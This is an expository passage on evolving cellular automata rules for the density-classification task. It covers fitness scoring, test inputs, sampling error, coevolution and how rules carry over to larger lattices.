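The evidence for the GKL rule is more direct. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber report in a 1994 follow-up, *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, that most of the rule's errors came from settling at the wrong fixed point, for example at all 1s when the ring had started with a majority of 0s. Those failures earn no partial credit, which explains why the rule scored about 0.98 on both measures.

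The formula implies the opposite for the average elite rule, because a large gap requires both frequent failures and many correct cells in the failed rings. The retest allowed extra time, which rules out the possibility that the rules only needed a few hundred more steps to reach the right answer. Some rings probably settled into a mixed state. Others may have been moving slowly towards the wrong answer but still had enough correct cells at step 320 to earn credit.

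A single mutation can produce the first kind of failure. Suppose a rule correctly clears low-density rings to all 0s, and a mutation changes its output for the pattern 0001000 from 0 to 1. A lone 1 with enough 0s around it now stays in place indefinitely. If half of the inputs should end at all 0s and each of those now ends with three stray 1s, $F$ falls by only $0.5 \times 3/149$, or about 0.01, which is less than the ordinary variation from one set of inputs to the next. $P$ can fall by as much as 0.5, because all of those rings now fail.

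The damaged rule and the original would get nearly the same partial-credit score, so both could easily stay in the elite. Because each child had several mutations and the elite was so large, it could hold many rules with small defects of this kind. Whether such defects caused most of the gap is unknown, but a histogram of the final states would have shown whether they did.

The retest covered only rules that had already survived selection on partial credit, so it could not show whether selecting on exact success would have kept better ones. Mitchell and colleagues ran the algorithm another 30 times to find out.

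## Does rewarding only exact success produce better rules?

Rewarding only exact success improved the average elite rule but not the best one. In the second 1993 experiment, Mitchell and colleagues gave a rule credit for an input only if every cell in the final ring was correct. They changed nothing else and again ran the search 30 times. The best exact performance was about 0.95, the same as before and still below the GKL rule's 0.98. The mean for the elite rules, which had been much lower than the best under partial credit, was now close to the best.

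Small defects in many of the partial-credit rules would explain the higher mean. For example, a mutation that leaves a few stray 1s behind hardly changes partial credit but can lower exact success by 0.5. For a rule with exact success near 0.95, the score varies by only about 0.013 between sets of 300 inputs, so selection on exact success would usually remove the damaged rule at once.

Two differences in measurement complicate the comparison, but neither explains the result. The partial-credit rules had 1,000 steps in their retest, while the exact-success rules had about 320 during evolution, which favours the partial-credit rules. Mitchell and colleagues do not mention retesting the exact-success rules on new inputs, which could favour those rules, because rules that enter an elite partly by luck score better on the inputs used to select them. With this amount of noise, however, the effect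 is only about 0.01.

The choice of score therefore matters most to someone who takes an arbitrary rule from the final elite. Retesting the whole elite for exact success and keeping the best rule would have worked about equally well with either score.

### Different first steps towards the same strategy

In their 1994 follow-up, Mitchell and colleagues describe the results under the two scores as "qualitatively similar" and use only exact success from then on. Their account of the new runs shows that only the early stages differed.

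| Stage | Best rules under partial credit | Best rules under exact success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random tables, with near-constant rules slightly ahead | Rules that send every ring to the same state |
| 2 | Tables whose outputs roughly follow the local majority | Near-constant rules that also get some very lopsided rings of the other kind right |
| 3 | Block-expanding rules | Block-expanding rules |
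| 4 | Better-tuned block-expanding rules | Better-tuned block-expanding rules |

Partial credit barely distinguishes constant rules from disordered ones in the first generation. Exact success separates them sharply, but it favours the constant rules, which give the same output whatever the input.

A constant rule can then improve in small steps. A rule that sends every ring to all 0s already gets half the inputs right, and it gains more by sending rings that are almost all 1s to all 1s. Density-uniform inputs include many such rings. Block expansion also gets rings with smaller majorities of 1s right. Some of the contrast in the table may come from how the stages were described, since Mitchell and colleagues say they defined them more rigorously in 1994.

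### Three hundred runs without partial credit

Crutchfield and colleagues later ran the search 300 times with no partial credit. Each run lasted 100 generations, with a population of 100 rules. In every generation, they tested each rule on 100 density-uniform inputs with a limit of 298 steps. They then copied the top 20 rules unchanged and bred the other 80 from those 20, with about two mutations per child.

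| Strategy of the best rules | Runs | Exact performance of two examples on unbiased inputs, N = 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for almost every input | 11 | 0.500 and 0.499 |
| Block expansion | 280 | 0.656 and 0.643 |
| Particles | 9 | 0.775 and 0.766 |

Particle rules, which use moving boundaries to compare the sizes of distant regions, appeared in 3% of the runs. Rewarding only exact success can therefore lead a search beyond block expansion, but it rarely did with these settings. In nearly 4% of the runs, the search never got beyond the constant rules that gave it a start.

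All 300 runs in this tally used the same score, so they cannot show whether exact success finds particle rules more often than partial credit does. The 1993 comparison used both scores but was too small to detect such a difference. If 3% of runs produce a particle rule, a set of 30 runs will produce none about 40% of the time. Finding none in 30 runs is compatible with any true rate up to about 10%. An experimenter would need about 750 runs with each score to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 3% to 6%.

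The 11 failures are also not enough to show that partial credit prevents a search from getting stuck at a constant answer. All 30 partial-credit runs in 1993 reached block expansion, but if 11 in 300 runs get stuck, a set of 30 would contain no stuck runs about one time in three.

### Why both scores lead to block expansion

Density classification has two symmetries. Reversing the order of the cells leaves the correct answer unchanged, and swapping all the 0s and 1s swaps the correct answer. Swapping both left with right and 0 with 1 leaves the GKL rule unchanged.

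A block-expanding rule uses one of the two states as the default and looks for blocks of the other. Mitchell and colleagues call the move to such rules symmetry breaking. They conclude in their 1994 paper that it raises fitness in the short term but ultimately prevents the search from finding the best rules.

The gain comes from specialising, because each step from a constant answer to a well-tuned block length raises the score. A rule that handled both states equally would need several table entries to work together before it scored as high.

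Switching from partial credit to exact success leaves this incentive in place. Both scores give a constant rule 0.5, and both give a well-tuned block-expanding rule more than 0.9 on density-uniform inputs. Neither has a term that rewards a rule for treating 0s and 1s alike. If anything, rules specialise earlier under exact success. In the 1993 partial-credit runs, the populations first gathered around λ = 0.5 and began to move to one side around generation 35. Under exact success, the best rules in the first generation were already specialists.

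Evolving away from block expansion probably requires a temporary drop in score. If a rule spreads blocks of 1s through any region of 0s, some of the borders have to stop or reverse before a larger region of 0s can win. A mutation that merely stops them leaves unfinished many rings that should have gone to all 1s. These rings score zero under exact success but keep some partial credit, so the drop may be smaller with partial credit. There is no sign in the 1993 runs that this difference was enough to get past block expansion, since extending the runs brought no appreciable gain.

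Keeping the population more varied did not solve the problem either. In 20 further partial-credit runs, Mitchell and colleagues rejected any new rule that differed from the elite rules in fewer than 30% of its bits on average. The populations still settled on either side of λ = 0.5, much as before.

To show how specialisation relates to performance, the table below gives the number of 1s among each rule's 128 outputs, counted from the published lookup tables. The two coevolved rules come from a search by Juillé and colleagues in which the test inputs evolved along with the rules. Verel, Collard and colleagues (2008), in *Neutral Fitness Landscape in the Cellular Automata Majority Problem*, list them among the six best rules known at the time.

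| Rule | 1s among 128 outputs | Exact performance, unbiased inputs, N = 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Block-expanding, spreads 0s | 73 | 0.656 |
| Block-expanding, spreads 1s | 54 | 0.643 |
| First particle rule | 63 | 0.775 |
| Second particle rule | 68 | 0.766 |
| First coevolved rule | 65 | 0.851 |
| Second coevolved rule | 64 | 0.860 |

The better rules have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s in their tables. A search could therefore try to prevent specialisation by considering only rules with the GKL rule's combined symmetry. This symmetry ties each table entry to one other, which makes the search much smaller by leaving 64 free bits instead of 128. Four of the six best rules, including GKL, have the symmetry, but the restriction would exclude the two highest scorers, both of which were coevolved. A balanced table therefore matters more to a good rule than exact symmetry.

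### The case for partial credit

An exact score can't guide a search if every rule scores zero. Verel and colleagues drew 4,000 lookup tables at random and scored them for exact success on unbiased inputs, and 3,979 scored zero. At that rate, all 100 rules in a random population would score zero about 59% of the time, making selection in the first generation arbitrary.

The Mitchell and Crutchfield runs avoided this by spreading the starting rules evenly over λ, which supplied the constant rules that a plain random sample mostly lacks. The inputs also helped, because they included very lopsided rings, which are easy to classify. Crutchfield and colleagues found that choosing the starting rules and inputs this way let them find high-performing rules in half as many generations.

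The constant rules are a starting point, but they lie on a large plateau, a connected set of rules with equal scores. A rule has 128 neighbours, each differing from it by one bit. Verel and colleagues call a neighbour neutral if a statistical test cannot distinguish its score from the original's at 95% confidence. They studied two plateaus by moving from one neutral neighbour to the next, always further from the starting rule.

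| | Around 0.5 | Around 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of neighbours that are neutral | 71.6% | 25.5% |
| Average length of a walk, in bits changed | 108.2 | 33.1 |

Where exact success is 0.5, a search can change most of the rule table one bit at a time without measurably changing that score. This makes it hard to tell whether a mutation has brought a rule closer to a better strategy. The search may still leave this plateau through a portal, which *Fitness Landscape of the Cellular Automata Majority Problem* (Verel, Collard and colleagues, 2007) defines as a rule on a plateau with at least one better neighbour. A population that drifts widely across the plateau has more chances to reach a portal, so the 2008 paper recommends keeping the population's members far apart.

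The landscape also looks flatter when the search uses fewer inputs. Verel and colleagues calculate that an exact score can distinguish at most 113 levels of performance with 10,000 inputs, but only 12 with 100, the number used in the 300 runs. Neighbouring rules whose scores differ slightly on 10,000 inputs will therefore often get the same score on 100.

Partial credit could reveal some of these differences. For a given average score, it is also no noisier than exact success, because all-or-nothing outcomes have the largest possible variance. But this advantage may disappear near the end of a search. Mitchell and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 0.015 for partial credit on 300 inputs, the same as all-or-nothing outcomes would give for a rule scoring 0.93.

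Partial credit also helps less at the start than it first appears. For most first-generation rules in the 1993 experiment, it replaced a plateau at 0 with one at 0.5. It helped the search find local-majority tables early, but those rules were far from solving the task. All the plateau measurements above use exact success, so they do not show how much flatter or steeper the landscape would be under partial credit.

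Searching in a good region can help more than changing how rules are scored. Verel and colleagues compared the six best rules, after replacing some with equivalent mirror images, and found 51 table entries on which all six agreed. They fixed those entries and let the search change the other 77. Only 28.6% of random rules in this restricted space scored zero, compared with 99.5% in the full space. A genetic algorithm in the restricted space reached an average exact performance of 0.832 over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The result shows that exact success is enough to guide a search within this region, but not that a search could find the region unaided, because the region was defined using rules already known to be good.

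### Combining the two scores

Staged scoring uses partial credit at first and exact success later. Choosing when to switch is difficult. If every rule in the population has high partial credit but none gets any input completely right, they all score zero after the switch, and the search has no basis for choosing among them.

Ranking the rules by exact success and using partial credit only to break ties avoids this. With 300 inputs, one can add $F/301$ to $P$. The added term is always smaller than $1/300$, the value of one exact success, so partial credit can never outweigh a success. $F$ decides the whole ranking when no rule succeeds, and otherwise only affects the order of rules with the same number of successes.

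Neither method seems likely to produce a large gain on density classification. Constant rules already give an exact-score search a starting point, and symmetry breaking affects both scores. Combined scoring should help more on tasks where no simple answer is right often enough to start the search.

### When each cell has its own rule

Some searches cannot use exact success without a different design. In *Programming Cellular Machines by Cellular Programming*, Sipper evolves automata in which every cell has its own lookup table. For density classification, he uses a ring of 149 cells with radius 1, so each cell's table has eight bits. There is only one ring, and its cells' rules compete with each other.

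1. Give every cell a random rule.
2. Run the ring on 300 density-uniform inputs for 150 steps each. A cell earns one point whenever its own final state is correct.
3. Compare each cell's points with those of its two neighbours. If neither neighbour has more, the cell keeps its rule unchanged.
4. If one neighbour has more points, the cell copies that neighbour's rule. If both do, it takes a crossover of their two rules. Each bit of the new rule then mutates with probability 0.001.
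5. Reset the points and return to step 2.

Credit has to be local here because selection compares each cell with its neighbours. If cells earned a point only when the whole ring was correct, all 149 would always have the same total. No cell would have a fitter neighbour, so under step 3 no rule would ever change. Selecting on exact success would require several rings and a way to compare them.

Local credit has a related weakness. If a ring ends at all 0s on every input, all its cells are right or wrong together, so their totals are again equal. Evolution then stops, even though the ring is wrong half the time. The search can make progress only while some runs leave the ring in a mixed state.

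In one of the evolved rings, 146 cells had the same rule, number 226 in the standard numbering. It moves each 1 one place to the left if the space is free, so on its own it never changes the number of 1s. The other three cells' rules each differ from it by one entry. Two delete an arriving 1 when two 0s are ahead of it, and the third adds a 1 where two 1s follow a 0. These three cells can therefore move a sparse ring towards all 0s and a dense one towards all 1s. A single rule shared by every cell cannot give different cells these separate roles.

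Sipper reports a "performance" of up to 0.93 for these rings, compared with 0.83 for the best radius-1 automaton with one shared rule. He defines performance as the average score of all the cells, which is a form of partial credit. By direct calculation, three-cell majority voting also has a partial-credit fitness of about 0.83 on density-uniform inputs, but its exact performance is only about 0.15, because any two adjacent minority cells freeze. The best shared rule by Sipper's measure may thus fail on most inputs.

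Comparing the 0.93 with the results for shared rules of radius 3 requires similar care. Sipper (1997), in *Evolving Uniform and Non-uniform Cellular Automata Networks*, reports a best fitness of 0.93 to 0.95 in the earlier genetic-algorithm runs and describes it as the average fraction of correct cells. Both figures are therefore partial credit on density-uniform inputs, and on that measure the rings with separate rules came close to the shared rules with a much smaller neighbourhood and about half as many steps. But at this lattice size, an average of 0.93 means about ten wrong cells per run, so it does not guarantee even one exact success.

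Crutchfield and colleagues report that Sipper and Eytan Ruppin evolved rings whose exact performance on unbiased inputs was comparable to the first particle rule's 0.775. They add that the two gave no results for other lattice sizes and did not say how often such rings evolved. The 0.93 figure is not evidence for that comparison, because it measures something else on easier inputs.

Sipper's ordering task shows more clearly what partial credit can offer. The cells must rearrange themselves so that all the 0s are on the left and all the 1s are on the right, without changing the number of each. The right output depends on the exact number of 1s, so a constant answer is right for only about one in 150 density-uniform inputs. With exact scoring, the search would have almost nothing to select on at the start. Partial credit gives 0.75 to a ring that always shows 0s on its left half and 1s on its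 right. Sipper's search reached 0.93, which is better than that fixed pattern but doesn't show how often the ring was completely in order.

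## Which test inputs reveal the gap, and how many are needed?

An exact score can also make a rule look better than it is if the test inputs are easy. Typical block-expanding rules evolved by Crutchfield and colleagues classified about 90% of 100 density-uniform inputs correctly, but only about 60% of 10,000 unbiased inputs. Neither score gives partial credit, and nearly all of the drop comes from the kind of input. The larger sample makes the second score more precise but would not lower it by 30 points.

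### How success depends on density

Let $s(k)$ be the fraction of rings with $k$ 1s that a rule classifies correctly. At $N = 149$, the rule's two exact scores are different averages of the same curve:

$$P_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=0}^{149} s(k), \qquad P_{\text{unbiased}} = \sum_{k=0}^{149} \binom{149}{k}\,2^{-149}\, s(k).$$

Density-uniform inputs are equally likely to have any possible number of 1s. Among unbiased inputs, 95% are rings with 63 to 86 cells set to 1, a density of about 0.42 to 0.58. Only 16% of density-uniform inputs fall in that range.

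Block-expanding rules are weakest there. The table uses the same calculation method and idealised rule as earlier, where the rule looks for seven 1s in a row.

| Density of 1s | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 98% | 86% | 73% | 63% | 53% | 66% | 84% | 99% |

This rule scores about 92% on density-uniform inputs but only about 62% on unbiased inputs. Both figures are close to those of the evolved rules, so the block strategy is enough to explain the drop. Mitchell and colleagues measured the curve for one of their late-stage rules and found the same shape. Most errors occurred near a density of one half, and the band of errors was much wider than the GKL rule's.

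An experimenter who measures $s(k)$ at a range of densities can calculate either average from it and also see where a rule fails, which a single score doesn't show.

### Why the search trained on easy inputs

When Mitchell and colleagues trained on unbiased inputs, the kind used in the final test, the search rarely improved on the rules it started with.

As described earlier, rules first improve on a constant answer by classifying lopsided rings correctly. If an all-0s rule also starts to classify rings with more than 90% 1s correctly, its score on density-uniform inputs rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Its score on unbiased inputs stays at 0.5, because 149 fair coin flips practically never produce more than 90% 1s. A search that scores rules on unbiased inputs therefore doesn't favor the improved rule over the original.

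Mitchell and colleagues observed that later in a run, the improved rules classified low-density and high-density rings very easily, so these inputs no longer guided the search towards better rules. If two rules both classify every ring correctly outside the density range 0.42 to 0.58, only about 16 of 100 density-uniform inputs can separate them. Comparing them as precisely as with unbiased inputs would take about six times as many density-uniform inputs.

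Hard inputs worked from the start in *Gene Expression Programming* (Ferreira, 2001), which evolved logical expressions that compute a cell's next state from the seven cells it reads, instead of evolving the 128 table entries directly. One experiment used only 25 unbiased inputs. A rule earned a point for each correct answer, plus a bonus of 25 if it got at least one ring right on each side of one half. A rule that sent every ring to the same state earned only one point. In the fifth of seven runs, the search found a rule that classifies about 82.5% of unbiased inputs correctly. Both of Ferreira's experiments combined expressions with a bonus, so it is unclear whether the expressions or the bonus made the hard inputs usable.

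### Letting the inputs evolve with the rules

Coevolution is meant to keep the inputs at the right difficulty throughout. A population of inputs evolves alongside the rules, and an input scores well when rules fail on it. As the rules improve, the inputs should become harder.

The simplest version of coevolution does badly on density classification. *Coevolving Cellular Automata* (Paredis, 1997) illustrates the problem by treating rules and inputs as predator and prey. If most rules always answer 0, they fail on inputs with a majority of 1s, so those inputs take over. Rules that always answer 1 then spread, the inputs switch to a majority of 0s, and the cycle repeats. Each population keeps adapting to the other, but the rules do not get better at the task. The paper's subtitle, *Be Aware of the Red Queen!*, refers to this kind of race without progress.

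Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolutionary Learning*, made coevolution work by rewarding inputs at densities that helped to distinguish the rules in the current population, and penalising inputs at densities that did not. An input that every rule fails, or that every rule solves, does not help the search identify which rules are better.

They also used resource sharing, which gives a rule more credit for solving inputs that few other rules solve. In a simple version, the rules that solve an input split one point equally, so each earns 0.02 if 50 rules solve it and 0.5 if only two do. A rule that handles unusual cases can then survive even if it gets only an ordinary number of inputs right.

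The best rule from this search scored 0.863 on 100,000 unbiased inputs, compared with 0.775 for the better of the two published particle rules from the 300 runs described earlier. More than 30% of Juillé and Pollack's runs produced a rule that scored at least 0.70, compared with about 3% of those 300.

That comparison overstates the benefit of coevolution. In *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield (2000) repeated the method with the same settings and added two controls. They ran each version 50 times, with 200 rules and 1,000 generations per run. The table shows the share of runs in which at least one rule reached each score on unbiased inputs.

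| Version | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 100% | 29% | 18% | 6% |
| Resource sharing only | 100% | 43% | 37% | 10% |
| Resource sharing and coevolution | 100% | 47% | 45% | 27% |

With neither technique, 29% of runs reached 0.70, compared with 3% of the 300 earlier runs. The earlier runs had half as many rules and a tenth as many generations, so most of the improvement over that 3% seems to come from a larger and longer search.

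Werfel and colleagues conclude that resource sharing contributes more than coevolution. The results at 0.75 fit this, since sharing raises the rate by 19 points and coevolution adds another 8. At 0.80 the order is reversed, as sharing adds 4 points and coevolution adds 17. With 50 runs per version, differences of 17 to 19 points are only about twice their standard error, so the evidence for either technique is modest. Werfel and colleagues also didn't test coevolution alone, because Paredis had found that it never reached 0.70, but Paredis had used a different form of coevolution.

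Resource sharing was meant to keep the population varied, and it seems to have done so. The average number of table entries on which two rules differed fell from about 18 to 12 over nearly 800 generations in a typical run with neither technique. The average stayed near 17.5 in a run with sharing alone and rose from about 15 to 21 in a run with both techniques.

In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell found a much larger benefit from evolving the inputs. They placed 900 rules and 900 inputs on a grid, where each rule was tested on nine nearby inputs and competed with its neighbours. An input scored zero if the rule at its site classified it correctly. Otherwise, it scored the distance between its density and one half, so the highest-scoring inputs were misclassified rings with densities far from one half.

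| Inputs | Runs that found a particle rule, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fresh density-uniform inputs each generation | 2 |
| Densities evolve, arrangement of cells random | 23 |
| Whole inputs evolve | 86 |

The evolved inputs exposed the weakness of the block strategy. Many contained what Pagie and Mitchell call a deceptive block, a run of seven or more equal cells that would appear in fewer than 1% of random rings with the same density. For example, a ring with only 25% 1s might have seven of them side by side. A rule that spreads blocks of seven 1s gets this ring wrong, and adjusting the block length doesn't fix this, because the inputs can evolve longer blocks. When only the densities evolved, the inputs could not inherit deceptive blocks, and the number of successful runs fell from 86 to 23.

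Evolving whole inputs found particle rules more often than evolving only their densities, but training against such unusual inputs made the best rules perform worse on unbiased ones. The best particle rules averaged 0.76 on unbiased inputs when whole inputs evolved, compared with 0.80 when only the densities did.

The size of the benefit also depends on the rest of the algorithm. In studies by Pagie and Mitchell and by Werfel and colleagues, each run tested rules on inputs about 40 million times. With density-uniform inputs and no resource sharing, 2% of Pagie and Mitchell's runs found high-performing rules, compared with 29% of Werfel and colleagues' runs, though the studies used slightly different thresholds for high performance. Pagie and Mitchell's search had no crossover and tested each rule on only nine inputs per generation, either of which might explain its low rate.

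Evolved inputs are useful for training, but a score on them is hard to interpret. Pagie and Mitchell took five particle rules from the end of one run and tested them on inputs from earlier generations. The rules did better on inputs from the block-expanding period than on random rings with the same densities, and worse on inputs from the particle period. Crutchfield and colleagues describe the unbiased score as a lower bound on other measures, because densities near one half are the hardest. This bound is a reasonable guide when the cells are arranged at random, but inputs that have evolved to defeat a rule can be even harder.

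### How many inputs a score needs

If a rule's true exact performance is $P$, its score on $n$ independent inputs has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}.$$

About two-thirds of measured scores fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% fall within two.

| Number of inputs | True score 0.65 | True score 0.85 | True score 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
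| 300 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |

The formula matches measured results. Crutchfield and colleagues tested each of their six example rules 100 times, with 10,000 unbiased inputs each time, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.005.

A sample of 300 may be enough to separate a block-expanding rule from a constant one, but comparing two good rules takes many more inputs, because the errors in both scores add to the uncertainty. For two rules with true scores of 0.85 and 0.86, each tested on its own $n$ inputs, the standard error of the difference is

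$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.86 \times 0.14}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.248}{n}}.$$

The difference of 0.01 equals two standard errors when each rule is tested on about 10,000 inputs. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. To exceed that threshold in four trials out of five, each rule would need about 20,000 inputs.

Testing both rules on the same inputs can reduce the number of inputs needed. Inputs that both rules get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores, so the uncertainty depends only on how often exactly one rule is right. If that happens on 10% of inputs, about 4,000 shared inputs give the same precision as 10,000 separate ones. If the rules fail on unrelated inputs, it happens on about 25% of inputs, and sharing them doesn't reduce the number needed.

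Chance also affects how many inputs have a majority of 1s. With 100 random inputs, that number typically differs from 50 by about five, and even the 51-to-49 split described earlier gives one constant rule a higher score than its opposite. With 10,000 inputs, the constant rules' scores still vary by about 0.005. Drawing exactly half of the inputs from those with a majority of 1s and half from those with a majority of 0s removes this variation. Reporting the score for each group separately also reveals a constant rule, because it gets 1.00 on one group and 0.00 on the other.

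### Why the best score is usually too high

A search selects the rule with the highest of many noisy scores, and that rule tends to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose 100 rules all have a true score of 0.90 and each is tested on its own set of 100 inputs. The highest score will average about 0.97. This upward bias is smaller if all the rules are tested on the same inputs, because an easy set then raises every score together.

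One of Ferreira's rules, from an experiment with 100 unbiased inputs and a population of 50, shows how large the effect can be. Its training score of 393 consisted of three bonuses of 100 plus 93 correct answers out of 100, but it got only 82.55% right on 100,000 unbiased inputs. That drop of more than ten points is nearly three standard errors for a sample of 100. It would be surprising for a rule chosen in advance, but the search had compared about 2,000 scores by the time it found this one.

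Drawing fresh inputs in every generation, as Mitchell and colleagues do, corrects for this because a rule that got into the elite by luck has no advantage on the next 100 inputs. Retesting only the survivors also avoids running many tests on plainly bad rules.

The same bias recurs at the end of the search if an experimenter scores the whole final elite on 10,000 inputs and reports the highest score, because those inputs also helped to choose the rule. To estimate its performance fairly, the experimenter can measure the chosen rule on a separate set of inputs that was not used in training or selection.

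### The record on unbiased inputs

The usual benchmark is exact performance on 10,000 unbiased inputs at $N = 149$. Verel and colleagues report scores on samples of this size for the six best rules they knew of. The table adds Ferreira's two rules and a larger test of the best coevolved rule.

| Rule | Method | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GKL | By hand | 0.815 | |
| Davis | By hand | 0.818 | |
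| Das | By hand | 0.823 | |
| Andre, Bennett and Koza | Genetic programming | 0.824 | |
| Ferreira, 25 training inputs | Gene expression programming | | 0.8251 |
| Ferreira, 100 training inputs | Gene expression programming | | 0.8255 |
| Juillé and Pollack, first rule | Coevolution | 0.851 | |
| Juillé and Pollack, second rule | Coevolution | 0.860 | 0.863 |

In *Discovery by Genetic Programming of a Cellular Automata Rule*, Andre, Bennett and Koza (1996) used genetic programming, which evolves small programs instead of strings of bits. The full title describes their rule as better than any then known for the task. A sample of 10,000 test inputs is too small to confirm this, because each score has a standard error of about 0.004 and the scores of the first four rules in the table differ by at most 0.009.

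Ferreira reports that both new rules beat the one from genetic programming, but by only 0.0011 and 0.0015. Ferreira's rules were also limited to 298 steps while the other had 320, which puts them at a disadvantage because extra steps can only add successes. Sampling error matters more than this difference. Crutchfield and colleagues measured 0.828 for a rule from the same genetic-programming work, which is above both of Ferreira's scores. Confirming a true lead of 0.0015 at two standard errors would take about half a million separate inputs per rule, so it is best to treat the scores as a tie.

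Ferreira's advantage in computation is much clearer. Andre and colleagues used a population of 51,200 rules, and by Ferreira's count their search tested a rule on an input about 2.6 billion times. A single run of Ferreira's smaller experiment needed 37,500 such tests, and all seven runs together needed 262,500, about 10,000 times fewer than the search by Andre and colleagues.

Sampling error cannot explain the coevolved rules' lead. The difference between 0.851 and 0.824 is about five standard errors on samples of 10,000. The second coevolved rule's two scores, 0.860 and 0.863, are consistent with each other. Crutchfield and colleagues suggested that about 0.85 was close to the upper limit for two-state rules of radius 3. In 2007, Verel and colleagues still gave 0.86 as the best known result.

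Wolz and de Oliveira, in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*, then combined several evolutionary methods and found a few thousand rules that beat the best one known. If the best known rule was still the coevolved one, all of the new rules score above 0.86. Picking the best of so many close candidates requires especially careful testing. If 3,000 rules all had a true score of about 0.86, the highest score on 10,000 inputs would be about 0.012 too high through luck alone, more than the difference between the two coevolved rules.

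## Does success at the training size carry over to larger lattices?

Most evolved rules that succeed at the training size do not succeed on larger lattices. The records in the previous section are for rings of 149 cells, the usual training size. Crutchfield and colleagues also tested their example rules on rings of 599 and 999 cells, using unbiased inputs and a limit of 2N steps. Each figure is the mean of 100 tests, so sampling error is about 0.0005.

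| Rule | N = 149 | N = 599 | N = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always ends at all 0s | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Block-expanding, spreads 0s | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Block-expanding, spreads 1s | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| First particle rule | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Second particle rule | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.641 |

The block-expanding rules beat a constant answer by about 0.15 on the smallest ring and by almost nothing on the largest. The first particle rule keeps 83% of its lead, and the second keeps 53%. Scores from Mitchell and colleagues show the same pattern for another rule of each type. The block-expanding rule falls from 0.652 to 0.503, and the particle rule falls from 0.769 to 0.714.

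### Why block-expanding rules collapse

The rule that spreads 1s starts from a block of about seven. Its lookup table fixes that length, but a longer ring has more places where such a block can occur by chance. The figures below come from direct calculation, not a published experiment, and use the same idealised rule as before, with its threshold of seven 1s in a row.

| | N = 149 | N = 599 | N = 999 |
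|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seven 1s in a row, unbiased inputs | 45% | 91% | 98% |
| Density at which that chance is 50% | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Exact performance of the idealised rule, unbiased inputs | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

At N = 149, the rule switches from answering 0 to answering 1 at a density of about 0.51, almost exactly where the task requires. At N = 999, it switches at about 0.38. Nearly all unbiased inputs of that size have densities between 0.45 and 0.55, so a rule that was supposed to default to 0s answers 1 almost every time.

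The evolved rules' scores fall even faster than this. The rule that spreads 0s needs a block of about eight, and unbroken blocks of eight 0s occur in only 70% of unbiased inputs at N = 599 and 86% at N = 999. An idealised rule with that threshold would still score 0.58 and 0.55, but the measured scores were 0.523 and 0.504. This is probably because the evolved rules also spread some blocks with gaps in them, and these become common on long rings too.

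Mitchell and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to the lattice size. The search tested every rule at N = 149, so it did not penalise a block length that suited only that size. Retuning the length would recover part of the loss. With a threshold of nine, the idealised rule would score about 0.57 at N = 999, still below its 0.62 at N = 149.

### How particle rules compare distant regions

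The first particle rule works much like a mirror image of the GKL rule, so its standing border has ones on the left and zeros on the right. Suppose the first few steps have turned a ring of 149 cells into a block of 85 ones and a block of 64 zeros.

1. The checkerboard that forms at the other border grows into both blocks by one cell per step. After 64 steps, it has used up the 0s and reached the standing border, with 21 1s left on its other side.
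2. A fast border now replaces the standing one, and the 1s behind it advance over the checkerboard. It starts 128 cells behind the checkerboard's other edge and gains two cells per step, so it catches up after another 64 steps. At step 128 the whole ring is 1s.

The result depends only on which edge of the checkerboard reaches the standing border first, and therefore on which block is shorter. The rule contains no threshold length, so if both blocks were ten times as long, every stage would take ten times as long and the result would be the same. The process takes about twice as many steps as the length of the shorter block, so at most about N steps.

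Real rings start with many blocks, and the rule resolves differences between small blocks before larger ones. Suppose ten 0s and then fourteen 1s lie between a long stretch of 1s on the left and a long stretch of 0s on the right. The checkerboard between the two small blocks reaches a standing border on each side, which sends two fast borders towards each other. These meet and leave a new standing border. At the speeds that Crutchfield and colleagues measured, the 24 cells now hold eighteen 1s and six 0s, so the 1s' lead has grown from four cells to twelve. The new border then takes part in the next interaction, between larger regions.

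This process can also lose information. Crutchfield and colleagues found two kinds of error in the first particle rule. Sometimes the opening steps reverse the majority. One ring with a density of 0.48 had 65 cells in blocks of 1s and 44 in blocks of 0s by step 8. In other cases the block totals are right, but small blocks of 1s lie inside regions of 0s that cut them off one at a time. The second kind becomes more frequent on larger rings, and Crutchfield and colleagues attribute the rule's decline to it.

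The second particle rule has an additional weakness. The border that decides its contests moves, and one edge closes in on it twice as fast as the other, so the larger block can lose. On a ring that had settled into the same 85 1s and 64 0s, the rule cut off the larger block first and ended at all 0s. Blocks of nearly equal total size are more common in large unbiased inputs, which may be why this rule loses more than the first.

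The first rule almost always finishes at all 0s or all 1s within the time limit, even when it is wrong. Its failures therefore get almost no partial credit, and its partial-credit fitness would decline nearly as much as its exact performance.

### Three effects of a larger ring

The usual test on a larger ring changes three things at once, so a lower score there does not by itself show that a rule's strategy has failed.

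**The strategy may depend on size.** A block threshold tuned to 149 cells is the clearest case.

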